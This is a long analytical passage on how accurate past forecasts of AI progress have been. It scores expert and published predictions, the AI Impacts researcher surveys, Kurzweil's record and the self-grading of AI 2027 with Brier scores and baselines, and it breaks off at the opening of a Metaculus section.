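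The coding rules affect the results. "AI will come in about 100 years" stays at 100 years, but "AI will come within about 100 years" can become 50 under the midpoint rule. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that the two speakers probably mean much the same thing.

The 95 predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, all of them wrong, showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from both non-expert predictions and past failed predictions.

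The disagreement among the predicted dates is the most solid part of this evidence because it sets a minimum for their average squared error. As with a crowd's probabilities, that average equals the squared error of the mean date plus the variance of the dates, so it cannot be smaller than the variance.

In a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh report that the predicted dates, excluding those after 2100, have a standard deviation of 26 years. So even if human-level AI arrives on the average of these dates, the predictions' root-mean-square error will be 26 years.

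That is a large error, but someone with no special knowledge might do worse. By 2012 the field had gone 56 years without human-level AI, so Laplace's rule of succession would have given a median arrival date of 2069. If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, most people who published a date around 2012 will probably have been closer.

The 15 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because every predicted date that passes before human-level AI arrives counts as a failure, however good the remaining predictions are. The median of the 95 dates was 2030, so at least half of them still can't be graded.

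The cluster around twenty years is also hard to interpret. Someone who gives AI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will have a median forecast of twenty years away, every year until it arrives. One can criticize such a person for learning nothing from the wait, but the forecast isn't absurd, even though it fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Nor can accuracy be judged from the length of the predicted wait, since a prediction of twenty years was wrong in 1965 but may turn out to be right for someone who made it in 2010.

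Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason for pessimism about expert forecasts. Psychologists have found that experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks that can be broken into parts and give quick feedback. The arrival of human-level AI is a single event, and most people who predict it get no feedback. AI Impacts agrees that AI seems to be a field in which experts perform poorly, but says it hasn't investigated how poorly.

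### A misread column

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. The spreadsheet Armstrong and Sotala had published had no column showing who was an expert. They had apparently used a column about how each person had arrived at a date, where one of the possible methods was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not, which matches the paper's numbers of experts and non-experts.

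But the "expert" label seems to have covered both predictions by experts who relied on intuition and gave no further reasons, and predictions by non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An expert who offered a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks, Jürgen Schmidhuber and I. J. Good all appeared in both groups because the data included several predictions from each of them. These duplicates made up only a little over a tenth of the data. Grace also found AI researchers such as Marcus Hutter among the "non-experts", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the "experts".

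Both authors accepted the correction. Sotala, in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, attributed the error to a misunderstanding between them about what the data meant. He argued that the paper's broader conclusion still held because experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and the psychological research gave reason to expect poor performance.

He is right that those points don't depend on the column. But the comparison with non-experts was the only one that could have shown whether expertise helps, and it no longer supports any conclusion. The 2014 paper repeats the comparison, giving standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so those figures are unreliable too. Even if the groups had been divided correctly, the comparison would have shown only whether experts and non-experts gave similar dates. We can't tell which group was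 more accurate until human-level AI arrives.

AI Impacts cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's prediction, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions, leaving 65 in total. It then grouped people by occupation, separating researchers who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers. Armstrong used the same groups for an analysis that could replace the faulty one.

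| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The medians are based on only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. Still, the groups look quite different, which is the opposite of the original finding. People with no professional connection to the subject gave much later dates than AI researchers.

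### Why published dates may be too early

The groups may differ because AGI researchers know something that other people don't, or because of who chooses to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, and that the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI. If so, experts would give earlier dates than equally well-informed people picked at random.

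AI Impacts uses the gaps between the groups as a rough upper limit on this bias. The limit is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. The bias is smaller if differences in knowledge explain part of the gap, but we can't tell how much they explain from the predicted dates alone. We might not be able to tell even after human-level AI arrives, because if it comes early, people who entered the field because they were optimists will look like people who understood it.

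A second bias comes from which opinions reach print. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several ways this can happen:

- People are more likely to state a view that others don't share, and books are supposed to be surprising. This favours very early dates, but also very late ones.
- Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about its dangers than someone who expects it in a hundred.
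- Collectors often record "AI will arrive by this date" and ignore "it won't". Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of whether it can pass for human in conversation, by 2029. The MIRI data included the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor.
- Some opinions leave no trace at all. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, and those who expect it later may not.

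To estimate the size of this bias, AI Impacts compared published dates with survey answers from similar people, who didn't need a striking opinion to take part. The survey medians ranged from 2 years earlier to 23 years later than the published ones, and AI Impacts estimated that the typical difference was less than a decade. The true bias could be larger, because a survey usually asks for the year in which AI becomes more likely than not, while a published statement may name a later year that the author happened to be discussing.

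Early optimism about AI may partly be a result of the same selection. All six predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned data put AI closer than the median for the whole collection, which was 30 years away. If early predictions were no different from later ones, the chance of this would be one in 64. But according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the answers to a larger survey from the early period were not unusually optimistic, so the researchers who made bold public claims may not have been typical of their colleagues.

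### Do people predict AI just before their own deaths?

Another suspected bias is wishful thinking. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed that people tend to predict that technologies they hope for will arrive at the latest date they could still live to see. He named the idea after Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had collected predictions about uploading human minds into computers, and the dates reportedly matched the years the predictors would turn seventy, although nobody kept her data.

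Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would have.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a simpler test. If people expected AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, the predicted wait should shrink by about a year for each extra year of age, giving a strong negative correlation between the two. The correlation in the cleaned data is −0.017, which is practically zero. Wishful thinking of this kind therefore seems to have little effect on predicted dates for human-level AI. It might still affect predictions about uploading, which would save a person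 from death more directly.

### Famous predictions and Kurzweil's record

The 2014 paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh also examined five famous predictions in detail. One, from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, was that ten researchers could make significant progress in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. The proposal was careful and well organized, and some of the best-qualified people in the world helped write it, but the prediction was badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism of the time would fade, but he also wrongly suggested that digital computers were near their limit.

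Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a reasonable person at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus. These two cases show that credentials can mislead, but not how often. They may also be unrepresentative, because embarrassing failures by experts and surprising successes by outsiders tend to become famous.

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* included many predictions about computing and society for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of these statements, working in random order, and counted a prediction as true if it had happened by 2011. Volunteers on the website Youtopia graded the predictions less rigorously but more harshly, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*. Another group later assessed his predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*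 summarizes the results.

| Predictions and graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| For 2009, Youtopia | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| For 2019, volunteers | 24% | 67% | 10% |

Kurzweil judged 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 (94%) correct, and later 127 of 147 (86%). Both rates are about twice what the independent volunteers found. The graders also disagreed on how many predictions there were, with totals of 108, 147 and 172.

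Whether 42% is good depends on how well someone without special knowledge would do. *Assessing Kurzweil* claims that even 30% is far above chance, because these weren't questions with two equally likely answers. Armstrong and colleagues likewise call 42% impressive, since many of the predictions were specific. One prediction was that people would be harvesting unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers.

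But none of the gradings measured how specific or surprising the predictions were. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed assessors to ignore specificity and surprise, and gave "People will breath oxygen" as an example of a statement that counts as true. Without a baseline, the percentages don't show skill. A score of 42% would be excellent if well-informed readers in 1999 would have given Kurzweil's statements a 10% chance on average, but nothing special if they would have given them 40%.

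Treating each of Kurzweil's statements as a forecast of 100% would be too harsh, because he may not have meant to claim certainty and would get no credit for thinking of possibilities that few others had considered. On the assessments that reached a verdict, his Brier score would be 0.52 for 2009 and 0.74 for 2019, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

### A forecaster who gave probabilities

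Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, avoided this problem by attaching probabilities to forecasts he published in 2017. He later graded them himself and reported a Brier score of 0.22, which is a skill of 12% compared with always saying 50%.

Brundage's score of 0.22 beat the base rate only if between about 33% and 67% of the events happened. Outside that range, forecasting the actual share for every event would have scored better.

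Luck could also explain a lead of 0.03 over always saying 50%. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% or 30% on every question, the penalty on each is either 0.09 or 0.49, and the average over twenty independent questions has a standard error of about 0.04. A score of 0.22 is therefore consistent with modest skill, but a small set of questions can't show much more than that. Brundage's forecasts are valuable mainly because someone else can check the grade, which isn't possible for a prediction that gives only a date.

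### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop through 2027, with figures that readers could check. The group graded its own 2025 figures in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimating how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. In February 2026, it estimated that progress overall had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

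The individual results varied a lot. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix problems in real software, and the valuation is what investors thought OpenAI was worth.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

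The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. AI Futures Project averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue, then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than measures of what AI can do. That is a sensible reason, but the group chose the weights after the results were known.

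The result for coding time horizons depended on which version of the prediction was graded. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Progress was 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 66% of the pace in a graph they had published, which contained an error.

Another grade was low partly because the authors had overestimated how much AI tools were already speeding up AI research in early 2025. They lowered that estimate after a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that such tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then close to their original estimate for the start of the year. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said the grade was arguably too harsh, since there had been real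 progress over the year.

In July 2026 the authors raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at roughly 70% to 90%.

A percentage of pace is useful for describing whether a scenario was too fast or too slow, and the forecasters use it to adjust their later forecasts. But it isn't a proper score, and using it as one would reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark score has a 60% chance of rising by 10 points next year and a 40% chance of rising by 30, and is graded on how far the actual rise, as a percentage of the predicted rise, is from 100%. Predicting 10 points gives an expected error of 80 percentage points and predicting 30 gives 40, so the forecaster does better by predicting 30 despite thinking 10 is more likely.

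| Published forecast | Pace if the rise is 10 | Pace if the rise is 30 | Expected distance from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100% | 300% | 80 points |
| 30 points | 33% | 100% | **40 points** |

The forecaster would do best by publishing 30 points, even though 10 is more likely. The pace is the actual change divided by the predicted one, so a forecast that is too fast can miss by at most 100 points, while one that is too slow can miss by any amount.

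Another problem is that averaging lets opposite errors cancel. A forecaster whose predictions come out at 50% and 150% of pace averages a perfect 100%, despite being wrong both times. A proper score would penalize both errors. It would also account for the forecaster's confidence, but a forecast that describes a single course of events contains no probabilities.

The percentage also doesn't measure whether the scenario beat a simple rule, such as predicting no change. The best SWE-bench score was 72% when *AI 2027* came out, so a forecast of no change would have missed the mid-2025 result by 2.5 percentage points, while *AI 2027* missed it by 10.5. A no-change forecast would presumably have done badly on revenue, which was growing fast. Without such a comparison across all 15 predictions, we can't tell from either 65% or 75% whether the authors' knowledge of AI helped them.

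### Who chooses the predictions, and who grades them

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo was known for a scenario he had published in 2021 about the following five years. *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly everything right, but lists some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a growth in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. The record is impressive for such a detailed forecast, but people took an interest in this scenario because it had turned out well, and nobody has counted the similar ones from 2021 that failed. Singling out the winner of a large tournament creates the same problem, although a tournament has a list of entrants, so the failures can be counted.

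One remedy is to commit to the grading beforehand. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who thought expectations for AI were much too high, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year for 32 years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), he says he did this to show that he was serious. He can't quietly drop the failures, but he still decides which predictions failed, and that can greatly affect the score, as Kurzweil's 94% shows.

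An outside grader helps, but one who gives verdicts instead of scores still has a lot of discretion. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post, grades the main claims of a 2024 essay of the same name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three claims as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the grading easier to check. However, a prediction can stay on track for years and then fail, so an "on track" verdict doesn't show that the prediction was correct.

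Some predictions are too vague to grade. In a 1957 talk quoted in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date, though most readers would take the phrase to mean a few decades.

Precise deadlines have the opposite drawback, because a near miss is graded the same as a complete failure. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own one-year forecasts, predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It recorded a miss a year later, but spending subsequently passed that threshold. A forecaster who had given a distribution over dates could have received partial credit under the continuous ranked probability score.

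## Surveys of AI researchers whose milestones have come due

In a survey, everyone gets the same questions at the same time and can be asked for probabilities, whereas people who publish their own predictions choose what to predict and whether to predict at all. In 2016 Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three collaborators surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth of those they contacted, 352 people, responded. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey also covered much smaller achievements, and many of those forecasts can now be graded.

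### Thirty-two narrow tasks

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of 32 tasks, from folding laundry as fast as a clothing store employee to proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Each researcher received four tasks at random. Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. With 352 respondents, each half had at most about 22 people per task, so the median answers are fairly noisy.

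| Task | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 70% |
| Beat the best players at the game Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 90% |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2, 7, 15 | 25% |
| Write good Python code for a simple algorithm | 3, 10, 20 | 50% |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely | 10, 50, 90 | 5% |

A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab chooses to. This definition suits a question about technical progress, but it makes forecasts awkward to grade because, although a public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, the lack of one may only mean that nobody tried.

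### The first grading

Patrick Levermore (2023), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded the half of the survey that gave dates. He counted a task as met if an AI system had publicly done it by February 2023. That was 6.5 years after the survey, but "feasible" allows a year for building the system, so he compared the results with what the researchers had expected within 5.5 years.

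He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% interval from 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. He then tested whether other forecasts would have done better. If the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.27 (his summary says 0.26). If they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner, they would have scored 0.29. He also randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks once, which gave a score of 0.31.

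Levermore concluded that the researchers had been fairly accurate about the overall speed of progress and about which areas would move fastest, though he thought this should change a sceptic's mind only slightly.

### Redoing the arithmetic

Levermore published his whole table, so anyone can test that verdict. What follows is fresh arithmetic on the table, not his own.

To get one probability per task, he rounded down to the nearest probability the researchers had been asked about. For the essay, they gave a 10% chance within 2 years and 50% within 7, so he recorded 10% at 5.5 years. He rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. This reduces the 32 forecasts to three values:

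| Forecast | Tasks | Met | Sum of Brier penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The penalties add up to 6.80 over 32 tasks, an average of 0.2125, which is a skill of 15% compared with always saying 50%. But someone who had said 31% for every task, the share that was actually met, would have scored 0.215, and the researchers' skill against that baseline is only 1%. The 31% baseline was chosen with hindsight, so barely beating it doesn't make the forecasts bad. Still, a forecaster who knew only how many tasks to expect, not which ones, could have scored almost as well as the researchers.

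Levermore compared the researchers' forecasts with only one random reshuffle, which scored worse than average and so makes the forecasts look better than it should. The average score over every possible reshuffle is 0.267. Only about 17% of reshuffles are as bad as his, and about 11% do at least as well as the real forecasts. This is some evidence that the researchers knew which tasks would come first, but luck could easily explain the result. The test also treats the tasks as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

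The researchers' lead over the 31% forecast depends on poker, the only task with a 90% forecast. The AI system Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019. Without poker, the researchers would score 0.219 and a constant forecast at the new base rate would score 0.206.

Levermore thought his rounding had been unfair to the researchers. Drawing straight lines between each task's three dates and reading off the probability at 5.5 years avoids the rounding. The probability for the essay task then becomes 38% instead of 10%. The expected number of successes rises from 6.8 to 9.2, close to the 10 he counted, so the researchers had judged the total better than the rounded figures suggested. But the Brier score worsens slightly, to 0.216, because some of the probabilities that rise belong to tasks that weren't achieved. Angry Birds, for example, goes from 50% to 80%.

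The comparison with shifted dates holds up better, although the differences shrink:

| Dates | Levermore's score | His rounding rule, recalculated | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(Rounding forecasts below 10% down to zero, instead of up to 10%, gives his 0.27.) The original dates score best on all three versions. The researchers as a group seem to have been about right on the overall pace of progress for these six years. That is better supported than any claim that they could predict which tasks AI would achieve sooner.

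### Disputed verdicts

In his June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the same 32 tasks and disagreed with Levermore about only one. He counted the history essay as met in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, which brought his count of tasks met to 11.

Other verdicts were also close. The explanation task requires a system to explain the moves in any computer game that a machine can play well, in a way that satisfies a layman. Levermore first counted it as unmet but changed his mind after a reader objected. For the Python task, the system is supposed to receive only a specification and some examples of sorted lists. Public code includes many sorting programs, so it is debatable whether a model trained on it qualifies. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human StarCraft players in 2019 but didn't clearly beat the very best. Angry Birds may be unmet only because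 no major lab cared about it.

Changing these verdicts one or two at a time, with Levermore's rounding, gives the following:

| Verdicts | Researchers | Constant forecast at the base rate | Reshuffles at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's | 0.213 | 0.215 | 11% |
| Essay also met | 0.238 | 0.226 | 16% |
| Explanation not met | 0.188 | 0.202 | 8% |
| StarCraft and Angry Birds also met | 0.213 | 0.234 | 1.4% |

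The verdict on essays alone can make the researchers score worse than the constant forecast. In the last row, their score doesn't change, because a 50% forecast gets the same penalty either way. But two more of the tasks they considered likely now count as achieved, so they appear able to tell likely tasks from unlikely ones. A grader who knew how the verdicts affect these results could choose verdicts that support a preferred conclusion. Having people settle the verdicts without seeing the forecasts would guard against this.

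Alexander judged the 2016 answers "just right". He found that six tasks came earlier than the researchers' median date and six came later or were overdue, and he called the accuracy "mind-boggling".

The even split is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. At 5.5 years, the straight-line forecasts imply that about four of the 24 tasks the researchers thought less likely than not would have been achieved, and that about three of the other eight would not. By Levermore's verdicts, six of the 24 had been achieved and four of the eight had not. Both counts are slightly higher than the forecasts implied, but chance could easily explain the differences.

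Alexander also reported that only one 90% forecast had failed, the one for Angry Birds. Only three tasks had reached their 90% date by then, so the failure rate was one in three.

### The same question asked in two ways

All of these scores use the half of the researchers who gave dates. The half who gave probabilities were noticeably less optimistic. AI Impacts reports that the median answer for HLMI was a 50% chance within 40 years among those who gave dates, and a 30% chance over the same period among those who gave probabilities.

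The researchers were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference came from the wording rather than from one group knowing more about AI. The wording affected most of the narrow tasks too. Levermore compared ten of them and doubted that the effect was consistent. Across all 32, the probability group was less optimistic about the first ten years on 23 tasks, equally optimistic on 5 and more optimistic on 4, again using straight lines for the other group.

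This is a problem for anyone scoring "what experts believed". Suppose HLMI arrives by 2056, 40 years after the survey. The group that gave dates gets a Brier penalty of 0.25, and the other group gets 0.49. If HLMI doesn't arrive by then, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.09, so the same profession would look mediocre or good depending on which group the grader picked.

A second change of wording had a much larger effect. Some researchers first answered questions about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then said when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their median date for a 50% chance was 90 years away, compared with 40 years for the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Among researchers who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for all occupations.

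These two numbers can't both be right. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation, so full automation of occupations must be at least as likely as HLMI by any date. The contradiction is between group medians, and no individual need have held both views, but a grader who treats them as one expert forecast can show that it is bad without waiting for the outcome. Replace both probabilities with their average, about 5%, and add up the Brier penalties for the two questions:

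| By 2036 | 10% and 0.01% | 5% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither happens | 0.010 | **0.005** |
| All occupations, but not all tasks | 1.010 | **0.905** |
| Both happen | 1.810 | **1.805** |

The averaged forecast wins whatever happens.

Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had never thought about the question in these terms and came up with an answer on the spot. He points out that many of them worked on things like computer vision or robot arms, which wouldn't have given them a detailed model of when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts found another sign of this in that more than half of respondents guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher, even though the answers varied enormously.

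A single median year hides all of this. For the later waves of the survey, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range, such as that experts think full automation of tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. It seems best to score each wording separately and publish both results. If the two scores differ by as much as the experts' score differs from the baseline's, the scores don't measure much about expertise.

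### The ten-year answers

The first deadline for the group that gave probabilities passed in mid-2026. That group's median probabilities for the 32 tasks add up to an expected 13 successes within ten years. The dates given by the other group imply about 18.

The ten tasks that Levermore counted as met in 2023 are still met. The probability group had given them an average probability of 50%, ranging from 30% for explaining game moves to 70% for poker. Grading only these tasks would be a mistake because all ten were met, so a forecaster who said 100% to everything would get the best score.

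The researchers' ten-year answers look worst in mathematics, where they gave theorem proving a 5% chance. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The collection doesn't settle whether the milestone was met, because the task requires a system to routinely prove results worthy of top journals and to come up with the theorems itself, and journals take time to judge. The October date doesn't rule the collection out, since a lab could almost certainly have built such a system within a year of the June deadline.

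The other mathematics task was to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students. The group that gave probabilities also gave this task 5%, and the group that gave dates had a median of 35 years. Several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so this task is probably within reach, although the Olympiad is a different contest. If both tasks count as met, the probability group receives a penalty of 0.90 for each.

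For the full list, one can at least calculate how much depends on the tasks that Levermore left as unmet:

| Verdicts at ten years | Group that gave probabilities | Group that gave dates |
|---|---|---|
| Levermore's ten tasks and no others | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Six more: both mathematics tasks, essays, translation, phone banking, recognising an object from one image | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first row is surely too pessimistic about three years of progress, and the second is only an illustration, since each of the six tasks needs its own evidence. But the two rows show that the probability group's apparent lead could disappear, because its low forecasts score well only if few tasks count as met. In the second row, where half of the tasks are met, both groups do worse than someone who always said 50%.

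### The 2022 survey

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and a new sample from the same two conferences. About 740 people answered, of whom 45 had also taken part in 2016. Their task forecasts were much worse, according to Alexander:

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Alexander's date for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Grouping unfamiliar images | mid-2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
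| Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Easily searchable factual questions | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 | 2022 |
| High-school essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

By June 2023 he counted nine tasks that had come earlier than the 2022 median, and none that had come on time or late. Eight of the nine came before the date to which the researchers had given a 10% chance. (His list leaves out two tasks, on video and transcription, that he had counted as met when grading the 2016 answers, so the total should arguably be 11.)

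Some of the tasks had already been done when the researchers answered. These may have been trick questions, because people may assume that a survey about the future doesn't ask about the past. Alexander therefore looked separately at five tasks that he credits to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey. The researchers' median forecasts for these were 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years. Trick questions can't explain these five errors, but the errors aren't independent, because they all came from failing to foresee the arrival of a very capable general chatbot.

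Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with whatever wait sounds reasonable, so a task that seems hard but not hopeless might get "about six years" whenever anyone asks. If AI first did the task around 2022, that answer would look brilliant if given in 2016 but foolish within months if given in 2022. The data partly fit this explanation, since the researchers' dates moved later by a median of three years between the surveys. They would have moved six years if the researchers had always given the same wait, and not at all if they had stuck to their original dates.

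If he is right, the 2016 forecasts were good on overall pace partly by luck, because the usual waits happened to match the next six years of progress. It would also explain why the two waves differ much more in timing than in how well they separate earlier tasks from later ones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between which tasks the 2022 researchers expected first and which came first. For 2016, the correlation between forecast and outcome is 0.24 to 0.29 on Levermore's verdicts, depending on the rounding. The two calculations aren't identical, but neither suggests that the researchers were good at predicting which tasks would come first.

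### Later waves and the date of HLMI

Grace ran the survey twice more, in October 2023 and December 2024. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 wave, for which AI Impacts widened the sample from two publication venues to six. The 2024 results did not appear until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarizes them.

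| Wave | Respondents | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 wave. The 2061 for 2016 comes from averaging all the respondents' distributions, which is why it is later than the 40-year median from the group that gave dates.)

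The expected date barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This revision is consistent with the record on the narrow tasks, where the 2022 researchers had expected much slower progress than occurred. A large revision isn't a mistake in itself, since forecasters should revise when they learn something surprising.

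Differences between the samples could also explain part of the movement. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which makes it less likely that optimists answered more often. Only about 10% of the people invited to the 2024 wave responded. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, a fuller sample would have given an earlier date than 2042.

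The wording of the question still greatly affects the forecasts. In 2016 the forecast date for automating every occupation was 2138, 77 years after the date for HLMI. In the 2024 wave it was 2098, a gap of 56 years, which Portfolio reports that its authors can't fully explain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. Eight years of rapid progress and a much larger sample have narrowed the gap but not removed it, so small samples alone don't explain it.

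The newer waves also contain short-range forecasts. In 2023 the researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system could build a payment processing site and fine-tune a large language model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Those forecasts will soon come due, and a grader could still write down the criteria for success before looking at how the systems perform.

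## The Metaculus record and the dispute over "near chance"

Metaculus forecasts ought to be better than those from the surveys of AI researchers, who gave one forecast per question, often about something they had never thought through. Metaculus users choose their questions, revise their forecasts as news arrives and get a score each time. But in March 2023 a user reported that the platform's AI forecasts had been close to random, and two months later Metaculus published a rebuttal.

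### How Metaculus makes one forecast out of many

Anyone can sign up for Metaculus. Continuous questions, which ask for a date or a quantity, come with a range, and some let forecasters put probability outside it. Metaculus's administrators decide the outcomes. They annul a question if its wording doesn't cover what happened, and annulled questions don't affect anyone's score.

The Metaculus community prediction is a median weighted towards recent forecasts. Metaculus numbers the active forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast $n$ a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt n}$. With 100 forecasts, the newest has about 19 times the weight of the fiftieth.

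Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a weighted prediction (officially the "Metaculus Prediction"). It gave more weight to people with good records, then extremised the result (made it more confident) to offset biases that forecasters share. On questions that resolved in 2021, the two versions had Brier scores of 0.107 and 0.108, so the weighting and extremising made almost no difference across the site. That fits the advice in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* that someone choosing between a large crowd and a few accomplished forecasters should consider the crowd.

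### Who said "chance", and about what

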